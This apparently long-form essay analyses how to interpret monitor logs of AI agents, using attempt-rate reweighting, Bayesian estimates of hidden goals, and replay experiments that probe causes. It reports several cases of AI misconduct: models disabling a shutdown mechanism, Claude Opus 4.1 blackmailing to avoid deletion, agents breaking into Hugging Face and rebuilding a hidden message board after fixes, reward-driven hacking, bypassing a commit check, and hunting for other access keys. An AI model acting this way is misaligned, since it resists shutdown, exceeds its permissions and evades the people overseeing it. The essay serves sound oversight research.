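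Telling a model that people would review its actions had a less consistent effect, whereas similar notices greatly reduced cheating in Ghosh's experiment. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models, but they also say they often described this factor more subtly than the others.

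Even a large effect can have a harmless cause. In one setting, recent Claude models often failed to send an urgent email a user had requested, almost exclusively when there was a goal conflict. The transcripts showed that they had often asked the user for clarification first.

The researchers saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour at first, so they changed the settings until it appeared. If they had made these changes only in versions with a threat, removing the threat would probably have reduced the behaviour even if the models had no tendency to preserve themselves. They avoided this by testing each change on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. But the rates come from settings designed to produce misbehaviour, and some models' outputs included remarks about being in a test, so the rates and effects may not hold in ordinary use.

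### Applying a log to a new mix of tasks

A company that wants to use its agent for different work can reweight its log. It calculates the attempt rate separately for each kind of task, multiplies each rate by the task's share of the new work, and adds up the results:

new rate = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

Here *a*₁ is the share of sessions on the first kind of task that contain an attempt, and *w*₁ is that task's share of the new work. Suppose the log covers three kinds of task:

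| Kind of task | Sessions with an attempt | Share of old work | Share of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 0.5% | 90% | 50% |
| Deployments | 4% | 8% | 30% |
| Data clean-up | 10% | 2% | 20% |

The overall rate would rise from 0.97% to 3.45% of sessions without any change in the model. If the log had 10,000 sessions, only 200 would be data clean-ups, and 20 of those would contain an attempt. The 95% interval for the attempt rate on that task is about 7% to 15%, which puts the overall rate for the new work between 2.8% and 4.4%.

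Reweighting assumes that each kind of task has the same attempt rate in the new work as in the old. But the rate for clean-ups on a production database may differ from the rate for clean-ups on test data, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that rates can differ even between identical tasks if the agent has lost the rules in some of them.

The method fails when the new work includes a kind of session that the log lacks. Suppose 5% of the new work involves making payments, which the agent has never done, and the rest has the mix in the table. The other 95% would contribute 3.3 percentage points to the overall rate, and payments could add anything from zero to five more, with nothing in the log to narrow that range.

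A combination of conditions can also be new even if each condition is familiar. Suppose an analyst had data on three of the four groups in Ying and colleagues' table, but not on agents that had the forbidden tool without the rules. Removing the rules made no difference when the tool was unavailable, so an analyst who added the separate effects of having the tool and lacking the rules would predict a rate of 9.33% for the missing group. The actual rate was 55%. Removing a monitor can also create a new combination, because a log of monitored sessions contains none in which the agent knows that nothing will stop it.

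### Four causes of an attempt

To predict behaviour in situations the log doesn't contain, an analyst needs some idea of why the agent makes attempts. Anthropic distinguishes the four causes mentioned in the first section. An overeager agent understands the user's aim but does more than the user would approve of. In one logged case, such an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other access keys. An agent that makes an honest mistake may think a shared resource is only for testing. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice.

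Each cause would make attempts more common in different situations:

| Cause | Attempts should be more common when |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The request is vague or an obstacle blocks the permitted route |
| Honest mistake | Names, labels or permissions are misleading |
| Planted instructions | The agent reads material from outsiders |
| A goal of the model's own | The action serves that goal and detection seems unlikely |

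In another of Johnston's cases, a gold chalice isn't fragile but shatters when dropped because an angel has decided to destroy it. Planted instructions resemble the angel because they come from outside the model. The comparison is only partly right, since the instructions work only if the model is disposed to follow them.

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, but Bouke quotes METR's independent investigation (2026) as finding that they "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden software library broke into where it was stored, copied it and received the reward. A habit learned this way goes beyond overeager helpfulness, but it needn't involve a separate goal. It would probably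 recur on other tasks that the agent can pass by forbidden means.

### How much a block shows about a hidden goal

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a block should change their view of its cause. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a block is twice as likely with a hidden goal as without one. The odds of a hidden goal are 1 to 99 before the block. Multiplying them by two gives 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%.

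The factor of two is an assumption, and it should depend on what the agent tried to do. If an attempt to disable the monitor were 50 times as likely under a hidden goal, a single attempt would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to 34%. But a model that hid its goal carefully might make fewer visible attempts than an ordinary model, in which case an ordinary block would be evidence against a hidden goal.

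For a whole log, the analyst also has to include the sessions without a block. Suppose 1% of an ordinary model's sessions contain a block, compared with 2% for a model with a hidden goal. If the sessions are independent, a log of 1,000 sessions would change the 1% starting probability as follows:

| Sessions with a block | Probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% |
| 15 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 34% |
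| 25 | 94% |

Ten blocks are reassuring here because an ordinary model would be expected to produce that many. An analyst who doubled the odds for each block and ignored the other 990 sessions would instead put the probability that the model is not ordinary at 91%.

Blocks with a shared cause add much less. Suppose ten of the 20 sessions in the third row involved the same broken task, which would cause a block whether or not the model had a hidden goal. Those ten sessions then aren't evidence either way, and the probability falls from 34% to 0.05%. The same applies to retries of a failed command, if the agent would repeat it equally often with or without a hidden goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also shared methods and passwords on their message board, so one agent's discovery could lead to attempts by many others.

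Counting more blocks can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same number of blocks. Suppose the analyst also thinks there is a 9% chance that the software's summaries are losing the rules, which would double the block rate too. Lost rules then remain nine times as likely as a hidden goal, however many blocks the log contains, so the probability of a hidden goal can't rise above 10%. To separate the two, the analyst needs a test where they predict different results, such as restoring the rules and counting blocks again.

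### Follow-up experiments on a logged case

An investigator can run such tests by replaying a logged case and changing one thing at a time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It distinguishes misalignment, in which the model knew it was violating the user's intent, from a mistake, in which the model caused harm without realising it.

The essay lists ten worrying behaviours for which researchers later found benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They stopped when researchers clarified that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 was threatened with deletion and blackmailed the people responsible in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a line that told the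 model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals, so the line explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's task was to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a small file, which means saving it to the project's history. The library already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by getting around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

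The investigators first tested whether the model was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. When they reduced the number of errors, the model got around the check less often, as expected if it was avoiding work. They also asked the model what someone in that situation should do, and it never recommended leaving the errors, which made a misunderstanding unlikely.

They then looked for signs of a cover-up by letting the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. The model didn't choose the narrower review more often when it had cheated. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The cover-up test is the weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide its work.

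The same approach would work for a monitor's log. Suppose a monitor blocks an agent that tries to delete a script that records its actions, and the script was also slowing down the agent's task. The investigators could make these changes:

| Change to the replay | What fewer attempts would suggest |
|---|---|
| State that the script must stay | The agent misunderstood or guessed what was allowed |
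| Make the script run faster | The agent was trying to save time |
| Remove text from outside sources | An attacker had planted instructions |
| Make the script record a different agent | The agent was trying to avoid being recorded |

No single result would settle the question. For example, fewer attempts after the first change wouldn't show that the model has no hidden goal, because a model with one might also obey an explicit rule.

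The investigators first need to replay the unchanged case many times. They picked it because the agent made the attempt, so the attempt will probably be less common in replays even if they change nothing. If the agent makes it in only 10% of unchanged replays, a single replay with a new instruction has a 90% chance of showing no attempt even if the instruction has no effect. With 100 replays of each version, a fall from 40 attempts to 5 would be clear evidence of an effect, but a fall from 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

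These experiments need the same saved transcripts and files as the replays described earlier. The investigators also rely on the model's written reasoning for ideas about what to test, so a model whose reasoning they couldn't read would be harder to investigate.

### Whether the cause matters if the monitor works

One objection is that motives don't matter as long as the monitor prevents the harm. Anthropic's monitor works on this basis and blocks dangerous actions regardless of their cause. This is right for a single decision, since a deleted database is lost whatever the reason. Investigations also take a lot of work, so a company with thousands of minor blocks, many of them false alarms, could look into only a few.

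*If we had a misalignment warning shot* replies that the cause determines which remedy will last. If a model deleted monitoring code because it was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it would find a way around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive protection. The monitor's measured miss rate could also become outdated, because the model would look for actions the monitor misses.

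A repair can fail when the cause of the problem remains, as happened at OpenAI before the break-in. In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the package server where they kept their message board. On July 5 and 6, it removed the password the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could send to the server. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had built a new message board out of folder names, and soon afterwards one of them reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. The repairs had closed specific routes, but the evaluation still contained the unsolved tasks, and the agents still had the habits that training had rewarded.
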